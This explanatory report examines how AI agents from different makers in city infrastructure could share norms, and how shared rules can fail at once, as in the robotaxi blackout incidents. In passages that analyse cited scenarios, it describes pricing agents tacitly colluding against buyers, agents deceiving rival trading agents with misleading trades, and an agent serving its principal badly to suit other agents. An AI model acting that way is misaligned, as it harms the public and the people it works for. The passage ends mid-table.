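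How much the verifiers need to communicate depends on what they can measure locally. When demand exceeds supply on a power grid, the frequency of the current falls, and equipment throughout the grid can detect the drop. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) uses this to give each inverter, a device that connects sources such as solar panels and batteries to the grid, its own filter. In its simulation, the frequency at several inverters fell below the permitted minimum when the filters were off.

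The river gate has no local measurement of whether cars are on the road. Its verifier would need that one fact from the transport department, but not the traffic agent's plans or control of the traffic signals. Sharing one fact is far less centralised than modelling the whole city, and the check would be much faster. The verifier would still need the agreed ranking for a night when the water arrives before the last car has left.

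Local verifiers can also be biased if one of the parties runs them, like the dishonest host in the simulated town. Ghoroghi requires the verifier to be independent of every agent it checks. Keeping hundreds of small verifiers independent would take many auditors and a lot of calibration, which a small city may not be able to afford. A city might therefore start with the few limits where a breach would do immediate harm and the sensors are good, such as the depth of water on the river road, and leave the rest to audits and penalties.

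## How could agents from different makers come to share norms?

Audits and penalties can only hold an agent to a rule that it knows about. Suppose the water authority replaces its pumping agent during the storm season with one from another maker. The other three agents already have a rule that no agent draws the last 10 MWh from the shared battery on a calm night, in case of an emergency. The new agent could come to share this rule in three ways.

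| Route | How the new pumping agent gets the rule | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Its owner gives it the same text as the other agents | Agreement on the text |
| Inference | It watches when the others draw power and when they hold back | Agents that already keep the rule |
| Growth | It and the others adjust to one another until a pattern settles | Time, and room for mistakes |

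### Writing the norms down

Older multi-agent systems mostly used the first route. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes their norms as explicit, machine-readable and verifiable, while agents built on language models rely more on implicit norms that depend on context. An engineer can compare two agents' versions of a formal rule before either connects to the battery. Ordinary prose is easier for a city council to write, but two makers' models may interpret it differently, like the agents that both "share proportionally" but divide the same power in different ways.

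Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that documents are enough. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield argues that groups of people coordinate on shared judgements of what is acceptable, and that AI systems need to take part. *Altared Environments*, a paper in the same line of research, gives three reasons not to build a fixed set of norms into AI: nobody can spell out all our norms, norms keep changing, and people disagree about them, so developers lack the legitimacy to choose.

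These reasons matter less for agents that control a battery or a floodgate than for a general-purpose chatbot. The rules would probably fit on a few pages, and a public body could adopt them. But if four makers update their agents at different times, the agents may hold different versions of the rules for weeks. An agent that could also learn from its neighbours' behaviour might notice that its own copy was out of date.

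### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, designed agents that infer rules this way. The method has five steps:

1. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules and gives each a low probability.
2. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own goals but also obey a shared set of rules, which they know for certain.
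3. When another agent acts, the learner calculates how likely that action would be if a given candidate were a rule.
4. It raises or lowers the candidate's probability accordingly.
5. It obeys the candidates that it considers probable enough, for example those above 95%.

The assumption in the second step may be false at first. But once the learner starts obeying a rule, its behaviour gives the other agents evidence for that rule. If enough of them draw the same conclusion, the rule becomes shared.

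Here is one update for the new pumping agent, with invented numbers. It begins by giving the battery rule a 10% chance of existing. One calm night, with 10 MWh left and vans waiting to charge, the relief agent draws nothing. The pumping agent estimates that the relief agent would hold back 95% of the time if the rule existed and 40% of the time if it didn't, since the vans can sometimes wait until morning. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

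(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.21.

Further nights of the same kind, treated as independent, would change it as follows.

| What the new agent has seen | Probability that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| An agent holding back once | 21% |
| Twice | 39% |
| Four times | 78% |
| Six times | 95% |
| Six times, then one agent drawing the power | 62% |

An agent learns most from seeing another agent give up something it wants. If the vans were already full, the relief agent would have held back anyway, and the pumping agent would learn nothing. The pumping agent therefore needs to know roughly what its neighbours are trying to achieve. In the simulation, agents could see everything and calculate what the others would gain, but an electricity company may not want to reveal that much to the water authority's agent.

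A penalty would change what the breach in the last row implies about the rule. Suppose half of all breaches are penalised if the rule exists, but only 1% of the same power draws are penalised if it doesn't. Seeing an agent draw the power and get penalised would then raise the probability that the rule exists from 95% to 99%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents don't penalise each other. They comply because their designers made them treat breaking any rule they believe exists as a loss. A city could not count on every maker to do the same, especially for rules that are profitable to break.

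### Real rules and imaginary ones

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Some agents have the role of cleaner or farmer. The rules include prohibitions, such as one against taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

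One learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents that followed five rules. The 68 candidate rules could form about 300 billion billion sets, so the learner judged each rule separately. On average, it identified 83% of the rules the agents followed. Methods that learn norms by trial and error can need millions of steps.

However, only 32% of the rules it adopted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine extra ones. Some of the extra rules were harmless, since a duty to clean the river at 30% dirt also implies a duty to clean it at 40%. Others came from coincidences. Some learners concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and the learners therefore never saw anyone move then. Similarly, a new pumping agent that had never seen the river gate open on a Sunday might conclude that Sunday opening was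 forbidden, and nobody would discover the mistake until the gate needed to open during a Sunday flood.

The learner could also miss a real rule that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay their cleaners, but they often failed to because they had to chase the cleaners to do it. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule a probability of only about 40%.

Rules for a single role were also hard to pass on. In a test with six agents, two in each role, a novice replaced each agent at the end of its life. The group kept a ban on eating too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but it forgot its obligations even when they lived for 600. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents often gave up a duty halfway because they kept changing which uncertain rules to follow. Passing on duties would be harder still in the river district, which has only one pumping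 agent. Once the water authority has removed that agent, its replacement has no other pumping agent to learn from, so someone has to write down the duties of the job.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three learners together without any experienced agents. By following tentative rules and watching each other, they came to agree on some of them. The learners all began with a low probability for every rule, although the paper presents the result as convergence among agents whose beliefs initially differ. They therefore resembled newcomers with no established rules more than agents that arrive with different ones. Under Bayes' rule, an agent that gives a rule a probability of 100% will never change its mind, whatever it sees. If agents from two makers were certain of opposite rules, they would not come to agree by watching each other.

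### How well language models learn by watching

A language model can put a new rule into words itself, so it doesn't need a list of 68 candidates. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models find the right rule. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where the other agents follow a hidden rule, for example about which door to leave by or how to queue. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary rules so that models couldn't rely on norms they already knew. An agent that breaks a rule immediately gets a red X that everyone can see.

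After 200 steps, the researchers froze the newcomer's belief about the rule and tested the newcomer from new starting positions. To succeed, it had to complete its task without ever breaking the rule, even though taking the shortest route always meant breaking it.

| Newcomer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| Best human performance | 88.0% |
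| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |

The human result uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so a typical person would do worse. The two GPT-5.6 Sol results are a more useful comparison. Telling the model the rule more than doubled its success rate, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 30.3% of the time on rules for dividing a contested resource, which were its worst kind and the kind that matters most for a battery. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates may already be too low.

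The models learned very differently from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents. Their beliefs improved most after their own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a certain distance of anyone from another group. It then saw other agents come that close 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after it was penalized itself. A new pumping agent that learned this way might discover the battery rule by emptying the battery just before someone else needed it in an emergency.

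The best of four training methods raised a small model's success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A city could instead let a language model suggest possible rules and use a separate program to keep count of the evidence, as in the battery example, though it would still be easier to tell the agent the rule.

### A public source of rules

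Agents might not have to infer each rule if they could find out where the group's rules come from. Hadfield calls the institutions that establish and support shared rules *normative infrastructure*. In a model by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, a *classification institution*, such as a chief, the elders or a court, announces which acts are punishable. Ordinary group members then do most of the punishing.

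The announcement matters because punishing a breach has downsides for the punisher, and an agent that punishes alone achieves little. Many rules could support cooperation, as long as everyone punishes breaches of the same one. By the river, the grid agent might refuse power to an agent that broke the battery rule, but this would work better if the traffic and relief agents also treated the act as a breach. With a public list, all of them would know what to respond to.

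*Altared Environments* tested the idea in an early simulation with 16 simple learning agents, which were not language models. They could plant and eat berries of three colours. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. An agent got two points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and one point for any other. Berries ripened fastest when almost all of them were the same colour, but planting earned no points, so each agent had an incentive to leave it to others. Agents could also "zap" one another, which took 10 points from the target.

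| Version | Payment for zapping | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | No colour took over |
| Hidden rule | 10 points for zapping an agent that hadn't planted red, −10 for zapping one that had | Over 95% of the berries were red, but some agents stopped planting and few agents zapped them |
| Altar | The same, and a patch in the middle of the field displayed red | Over 95% were red, and agents increasingly zapped the right targets |

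The group with the altar earned the most reward, even without counting the rewards for zapping. Displaying the rule seems to have helped agents keep enforcing it after most of the group complied. But the environment rewarded agents for punishing correctly, and a city would have to fund such rewards or find another incentive. The altar showed red throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have switched to a new rule if the altar had changed.

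A newcomer may find several institutions that claim authority. The county and the electricity company, for example, might publish different orders of service. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, gave an agent running on GPT-4 an extra component for working out which institution a group obeys. Before acting, the agent asks whether the community would criticise the action and whether each institution would. It then gives more weight to the institutions whose answers match the community's. If the electricity company's weight halved each time its answer differed from the community's, five mismatches would reduce that weight to 1/32 of its original value.

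In the experiment, a newcomer joined a farming village where named chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. When the villagers ignored their only chieftain, a newcomer with the module learned to do the same once there were five villagers to learn from, while one without it often kept obeying. When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, the newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time. However, the villagers followed fixed scripts, and the researchers ran each test only three times. The module also finds the source that others obey, which may not have the legal right to decide.

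Two years later, Hadfield and other researchers returned to these modules in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026). A newcomer joined a group of agents that discussed exam questions. The group followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and answered only "No response" to anyone who broke it. Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Several kinds of module helped, but they also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case, a module treated a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required in every message, along with the one symbol that actually was.

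Making the habits burdensome did not solve this. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying is burdensome, but most of the modules kept copying, and the newcomers then did worse at both following the rule and answering the questions.

*NormGym* gives a more encouraging result. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook a meaningless habit shared by all the other agents for the rule, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules tested. However, it had already mastered these rules, and a red X is much easier to interpret than silence. A city could easily give its agents clear feedback too. When the grid agent refuses a request, it should state which rule the requesting agent broke, as the verifier does in Ghoroghi's office building.

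The infrastructure must also make it possible to tell who broke a rule. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registering and identifying autonomous agents. An article in AI Frontiers, drawing on a workshop Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026, recommends IDs so that people can trace harm to a responsible party.

### Norms that grow out of interaction

Writing rules down and inferring them both assume that somebody already has a suitable rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that this assumption won't hold in transport, energy and manufacturing. "Machina sapiens" is their name for machines that learn and solve problems independently. Different organisations will build and deploy these agents separately, so nobody can design all their interactions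 in advance, and rules based on fixed goals will fail when circumstances change. They propose that agents should adjust their own goals in response to feedback from one another.

Their example is a penalty for hoarding:

adjusted goal = original goal − α × amount hoarded

Suppose the pumping agent's original goal gives it two points for each unneeded MWh it reserves, because its owner fears running short. If α is 1, the agent still gains a point per MWh by hoarding. If the other agents' objections raise α to 3, it loses a point per MWh and so has a reason to release the power. Li, Liu and colleagues want such rules to keep changing as agents meet or fail to meet each other's expectations. They also allow for rules that forbid some actions outright to protect safety or fairness.

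Agents can develop norms by interacting, at least in simulations, as the groups in the naming game did with their biased choice of letter. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes agents that formed *metanorms* through conversation, which are norms about enforcement, such as punishing agents that fail to punish violations. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which agents create norms, spread them and check compliance. The framework reduced conflict among the agents.

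It is less clear that the norms will be good ones. Li, Liu and colleagues analyse stability with an equation in which a rule moves towards an equilibrium at a speed proportional to its distance from it. The equation assumes the equilibrium and doesn't show how agents would reach it. They treat an equilibrium that is best for the group as a special case, and under the same equation the agents would move just as smoothly towards one that served the housing estate last.

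The feedback may also come from the wrong parties. The traffic, grid and relief agents would find their work easier if the pumping agent gave less priority to keeping basements dry, and the people whose basements flood have no agent to give feedback for them. An agent that changes its goals to suit the other agents might become more cooperative by serving its principal badly.

Another objection is that norms that emerge this way can drift. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents lost their obligations over several generations without anyone deciding to repeal them. Many of the rules that the three learners invented also had no useful function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that such "silly" rules can help keep a system of norms stable, and *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) argues that telling them apart from important rules helps AI to understand human groups. But on a feeder, a pointless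 rule against drawing power at certain hours would leave vans uncharged.

People may also struggle to work out what the norms are. Anagnou and Salge point out that researchers designed how agents adopted norms in older systems, but may not know how language models adopt them. They add that work on building norms into language-model agents reveals little about the norms that groups of models develop on their own. An agent at the water authority could therefore follow a rule that nobody wrote and that isn't in its instructions.

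An emerging norm is much easier to read when agents vote on a written text, as the villagers did on the simulated lake. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* warns that the rules agents actually follow can easily differ from the announced ones, so the text still needs checking against behaviour. A city could let agents propose changes during normal operation and have people approve the wording before any agent relies on it in an emergency such as a storm.

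### Writing down what people already do

Most of the unwritten norms in a city are human ones, such as who goes first at a narrow crossing. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reports an attempt to extract norms of this kind and give them to AI agents. The researchers recorded 3,456 short encounters among 96 people in a game where one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Players earn 50 points for crossing first and lose points for changing speed. If they collide, the driver loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

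By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles:

- **Predictability:** Both players can tell early on who will cross first.
- **Complementary choices:** One player goes and the other yields, instead of both racing or both waiting.
- **Awareness of advantage:** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first, and pedestrians tend to be more careful because they have more to lose.

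They wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to imitate the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested the programs with 24 new people. Together, a person and a program scored nearly four times as high as with a prompt that only described the game, and 43% higher than the average for two people.

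The fourfold gain partly reflects how badly the basic prompt did. The social norms did only 12% better than a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions first. Still, people who played against the program with the norms also scored higher than those who faced any other version, so its gain didn't come at their expense.

Yang and colleagues also trained programs to copy the human players directly, without stating any principles, but none did as well. The program trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its data included no examples of anyone recovering from a bad start. These results support writing norms down even when they come from observation. In this study, people found the norms by analysing the data and gave every agent the same version, so the norms didn't develop among the agents themselves.

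The third principle mattered most when two copies of the same program met. Without it, both tended to make the same choice, like the two agents on the tripping feeder that had no way to decide whose turn it was. Differences in position and speed let them take different roles.

The method needs many examples, which cities have for road crossings but not for floods. A district that has had three serious floods in ten years can't compare thousands of good and bad decisions about its river gate. Simulated floods could provide more cases, but the value of their lessons would depend on how well the simulation captured people's behavior in a real flood.

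## When does sharing norms make things worse?

When all the agents in a city follow the same rules, a mistake in one rule affects every agent. Even a sensible rule can cause trouble if thousands of agents act on it in the same minute.

### Ten thousand water heaters

Suppose electricity gets cheaper at 1 a.m., and agents in 10,000 homes follow a norm of waiting until then to heat water. Each heater draws 2 kW for 15 minutes. If they all start at 1:00, they add 20 MW to the grid at once, and all of it disappears at 1:15. If they spread their starts evenly over an hour, only a quarter of them run at any time:

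load = 10,000 × 2 kW × (15 minutes / 60 minutes) = 5 MW

The homes use the same 5 MWh in total either way. A wider or narrower window changes the load in proportion.

| Heaters start | Load while they run |
|---|---|
| All at once | 20 MW |
| Over 30 minutes | 10 MW |
| Over 45 minutes | 6.7 MW |
| Over an hour | 5 MW |

The heaters' rule sends every agent to the same minute, whereas the rule shared by the two agents on the tripping feeder gave each a different hour. Learning from experience may not fix this, because if the electricity company responds to the peak by raising the price at 1:00, identical agents could all move to 1:15.

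Real thermostats could produce a similar peak. Lee and Zhang of Cornell University studied data from 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat maker ecobee. They warned that thousands of thermostats in one city could turn up the heat at the same time, before people wake, according to S&P Global (2022). If hundreds of homes keep a 6 a.m. setting, demand peaks at 6:05, Industrial News reports. In a New York winter, that is about an hour before daylight, so solar panels can't help meet it.

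This is a forecast about electric heating. Zhang told the trade site Utility Dive that the problem had not yet occurred because few homes had heat pumps. The customers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. A shared default also isn't a social norm, since nobody disapproves of a household that heats at 6:20. But the study suggests that agents can act in unison without communicating or knowing about one another.

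### One cautious rule in 829 cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

The trouble came from a second rule, which sometimes made a car wait for a remote employee to confirm that it could go. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems at first, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

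Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark signals. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a queue can grow. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal after every ten minutes of driving, and 40 assistants each answer one request a minute. If the cars ask for help at one signal in four, they send about 20 requests a minute. The assistants can easily keep up, and about 20 cars are waiting at any time.

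If the cars ask at three signals in four, they send up to 60 requests a minute, and the queue grows. It stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that the rest send just 40 requests a minute. By then 267 cars are blocking the road, each for almost seven minutes. That is more than 13 times as many cars as when they ask at one signal in four.

Asking before crossing may well be the safer choice for a single car, but the queue puts other people at risk. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges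 that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, a jam that is hard to clear if the system treats each car independently. Waymo's explanation is compatible with both views. It introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and said after the blackout that it was adapting the rule to its current scale.

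The outage is strong evidence that a shared procedure can fail everywhere at once. It is weaker evidence against shared norms, because the procedure was Waymo's own, and the four-way stop rule that its cars shared with human drivers mostly worked.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager said that cars in such a region no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One message to the fleet now replaces hundreds of requests. This should prevent the queue, but an error in that message would reach every car.

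### Were later outages similar?

The closest parallel is an outage in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of the road and couldn't move. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

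A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause, stating that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a shared rule to stop where they were. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. If this account is right, both fleets had a fallback that depended on a remote service, which every car needed at the same time. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, when its cars were back in some of Wuhan's suburbs.

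Two later incidents in San Francisco were less similar. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes how dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks, and some ran out of battery. The cars had the same weakness, but the immediate cause was congestion rather than a rule about asking for help.

Several robotaxis caused traffic jams on 18 November because they couldn't get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The Machine Record notes that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and that it paused the service at about 11 a.m. Having fewer cars on the road limits the damage from a shared failure, whatever its cause, but also leaves fewer for people who need to get home in a storm.

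### Cooperation at the public's expense

Nobody wanted the traffic jams in San Francisco, but in other cases agents may get what they want by cooperating in ways that harm people outside the group. The firms that divided the simulated Cournot market did this. Darius and colleagues describe how it could happen on a power grid, though this scenario, like their welfare one, is hypothetical.

In the scenario, AI agents trade electricity for utilities, for households with solar panels, and for *virtual power plants*, which combine the output of many homes and sell it as if it came from one plant. Two problems can develop. The first is *herding*, in which agents copy one another's trades:

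1. A forecast or news story leads several agents to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly.
2. Agents that follow price trends notice the rise and buy too.
3. Industry news sites report that the price is climbing.
4. Agents that read the news treat these reports as another reason to buy.

The price drifts away from the cost of generating electricity until the agents start to sell, or an event such as a power plant failure bursts the bubble. The scenario starts with a favourable forecast for renewable power, which is an odd trigger because extra supply would normally make electricity cheaper. A forecast of scarcity would be more plausible, but the feedback in the later steps doesn't depend on this detail. Darius and colleagues also cite evidence of herding in energy markets during past crises.

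The second problem is *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose two companies sell stored power that costs them $50 per MWh, and buyers take 100 MWh an hour from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $60, they split the sales and each make a profit of $500 an hour.

One company's agent then tries $64. The other could charge just under $64, sell everything and earn almost $1,400 that hour. But if the first agent responded by going back to $60, each company would earn only $500 an hour from then on. If the second agent matches the $64 price, each company earns $700 every hour. After five hours, its company would have earned $3,500 by matching and about $3,400 by undercutting, so an agent that looks that far ahead will match. Reciprocity can help agents take turns on the sagging feeder, but here it stops them from competing, and buyers pay $400 more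 an hour for the same power.

Collusion gets easier when competitors buy their pricing software from the same vendor. Darius and colleagues compare this to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. They give the example of RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. A lawsuit alleges that the software used landlords' sensitive data to align rents without any explicit agreement among the landlords.

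There is less direct evidence from energy. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing electric-car charging companies, which produced scores of 0.14 to 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion. They interpret these scores as moderate collusion. The British energy regulator Ofgem has also warned of the risk, but neither the warning nor the simulation shows that trading agents are already colluding on a real grid.

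### Staggered starts

The simplest remedy for synchronised demand is a shared rule that gives agents different start times. If each water heater's agent picks a random minute within the hour to start, the 10,000 homes will almost always draw between 4.7 and 5.3 MW once the first heaters have finished. The agents don't need to communicate or know how many other homes are taking part.

The main drawback is that heaters wait half an hour on average. Heaters that start in the last 15 minutes would also run past the end of the cheap hour. Starting all the heaters within the first 45 minutes avoids this but raises the load to 6.7 MW. The price must also stay the same throughout the window, because if the first few minutes were cheapest, an agent would save money by ignoring its random number.

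Random starts work less well on a cable shared by a few homes than across a whole grid. With ten homes, an average of 2.5 heaters run at once, but six or more run together about 2% of the time. Assigned slots would prevent such clusters but would require a list of who has which slot. The slots would also have to rotate, or the same household would always get hot water last.

Choosing at random is a poor remedy when agents have to anticipate each other. On the tripping feeder, agents that took turns earned about twice as much as selfish agents that chose at random. Drivers and pedestrians at a road junction also need to predict what a robotaxi will do.

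### Different models under common rules

A city could also reduce shared errors by having several models follow the same rules. Suppose an unusual event, such as a blackout, has a 5% chance of making any given model fail, and the models fail independently. A fleet of 800 cars could use one model, or five models with 160 cars each.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the fleet that fails | 5% | 5% |
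| Chance that at least some cars fail | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that every car fails | 5% | About 1 in 3 million |

Using different models therefore makes small failures more common but a total failure very unlikely. This is probably better for ambulances, which can drive around a few blocked streets but can't get through a blocked city. However, 160 stationary cars are still a lot, and someone has to test five models instead of one.

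The calculation also overstates the benefit if models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Different models offer little protection unless their backup support is different too. In San Francisco, five kinds of car would still have waited in the same queue if they had all needed answers from the same office. If all wireless communication had failed, a case Smith considers, no car could have received remote help.

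Darius and colleagues warn that mixing different agents can destabilise a market. In another part of their grid scenario, some agents follow price trends, while others help calm the market by betting against those trends. A third group deceives the trend-followers with small purchases that look like the start of a rise. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to produce an unpredictable series of bubbles and crashes. But these agents differ in their goals and tactics as well as in the models they run on. A common rule against misleading trades, if the city could enforce it, would still let the agents that calm the market operate.

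### Duties to people outside the group

The shared norms need to include duties to the public, because neither staggering nor diversity gives agents a reason to care about an ambulance behind them or a customer who overpays. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a new California law lets emergency crews declare areas that driverless cars must avoid. Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, contrasted the law's 30-second limit for responses with the 53 minutes a city employee had spent on Waymo's hotline.

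Meeting such a limit in a disaster requires staff who have little to do on an ordinary day. SFMTA also wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in exercises with the city. China has drafted a national standard that goes further by requiring cars to handle a lost connection safely on their own, according to 凤凰网. This creates a different risk, because a car that has to decide alone will sometimes decide wrongly. Waymo's cars waited for confirmation to avoid entering a junction when it was unsafe.

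Energy traders would need a duty not to keep prices artificially high. A written ban had almost no effect in the Cournot market, so someone would have to monitor their bids. But monitoring can backfire if it makes every bid public. Darius and colleagues identify transparency and frequent price changes as conditions that favour collusion, and an agent can match a rival's price much more easily if it sees that price immediately. A city could have traders report their bids to a regulator at once and publish them weeks later. Until then, customers would have to rely on the regulator to notice collusion.

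## What would a shared foundation have to contain, and who should write it?

A duty to make way for ambulances takes effect only when somebody with the authority to impose it does, and it has to fit with the other rules that the same agents follow. Three lines of work offer a starting point for the whole set of rules. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied how communities have shared water, forests and fish, in some cases for centuries. Tang's proposal, developed with Caroline Green, is for small AI stewards with limited resources and lifetimes. Ghoroghi offers a test for deciding which rules should be hardest to change.

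### Eight principles from farms and fisheries

Ostrom collected case studies of successful and failed commons and looked for rules that the successful ones shared. In a chapter of the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalls spending weeks on this without finding any. What the lasting systems had in common was more general, and Ostrom summarised it in eight principles:

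1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
2. What users receive is in proportion to what they contribute, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
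7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where a resource is part of a larger system, small groups handle local matters inside larger organisations.

For a city, this suggests that copying another city's rules may not help much, but copying the way it makes and enforces them might.

Ostrom came to see small first penalties as information, though they had puzzled her because, in theory, a penalty must outweigh the gain from a crime. An offender who receives a token fine learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else is reassured that someone is checking. This works on people who are willing to comply as long as others do. An agent that only maximises profit, like the firms in the Cournot market, would treat the fine as a small expense and carry on, so notice of the first fine should also go to the agent's principal.

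Michael Cox reviewed 33 studies that tested the principles. Of these, 24 were moderately or highly supportive, four were neutral and five were negative. That is good support, but it comes from people using forests, pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries, not from AI agents. The principles also explain only why an arrangement lasts. Ostrom attributes the decision to organise to other factors, such as the size of the group and how much its members depend on the resource. The four principals by the river might never organise by themselves.

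Critics found the boundary principle too simple. Official maps mark the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, but almost 80% of the farmers surveyed in one community on its edge knew nothing about it. Herders in Africa often have a home territory and a right to use other land in a drought, after talking to the people who live there. A shared battery could work similarly. Four agents might have regular access, while an ambulance depot outside the district could draw power in an emergency on terms everyone had agreed on beforehand.

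Ostrom and Edella Schlager also divided ownership into five rights: to enter, to take, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Schlager found that inshore fishers who had the first three could organise themselves, and that the right to exclude outsiders helped further, while the right to sell mattered less. The same division is useful for software. The pumping agent could have the right to take power, while its principal kept the rights to change the caps, admit a fifth agent and sell the pumping agent's share.

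### The principles as software

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote the first six principles as logical rules that a program can follow. For example, if an agent appeals successfully, the software lowers the agent's penalty level by one and removes one offence from its record. The seventh principle holds automatically in their simulation because there is no outside government. They left the eighth for later work.

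In the simulation, 100 members and 20 outsiders could draw on a pool that held up to 10,000 units and refilled at a varying rate. Each version had 100 runs of up to 500 rounds. At first, every member was honest but half the outsiders stole. With boundaries alone, every pool ran dry after about 140 rounds. When an allocation rule was added, a fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long. When members could also vote each round on how to divide the pool, all 100 runs lasted the full 500 rounds.

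The gain from voting is better evidence for the value of frequent updates than for the value of letting users decide. Without the vote, an outside authority chose between the same methods by the same reasoning, but only once every 50 rounds.

Pitt and colleagues then made half the members cheat and let some honest ones make mistakes. Rules for boundaries, allocation and voting were no longer enough, and four-fifths of the pools were empty before round 140. Adding monitoring saved most of these pools, but the institution expelled members for a first offence and lost more than half its membership, often over honest mistakes. Adding graduated penalties prevented every collapse and kept many more members. Adding appeals kept even more, but a few pools ran out because some cheats won their appeals and had less reason to reform.

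Monitoring ten members also used up 500 units of the resource each round, a twentieth of a full pool. Each percentage below is the amount the agents took over a whole run as a share of the most they could have taken.

| Members checked each round | All members honest | Half the members cheat |
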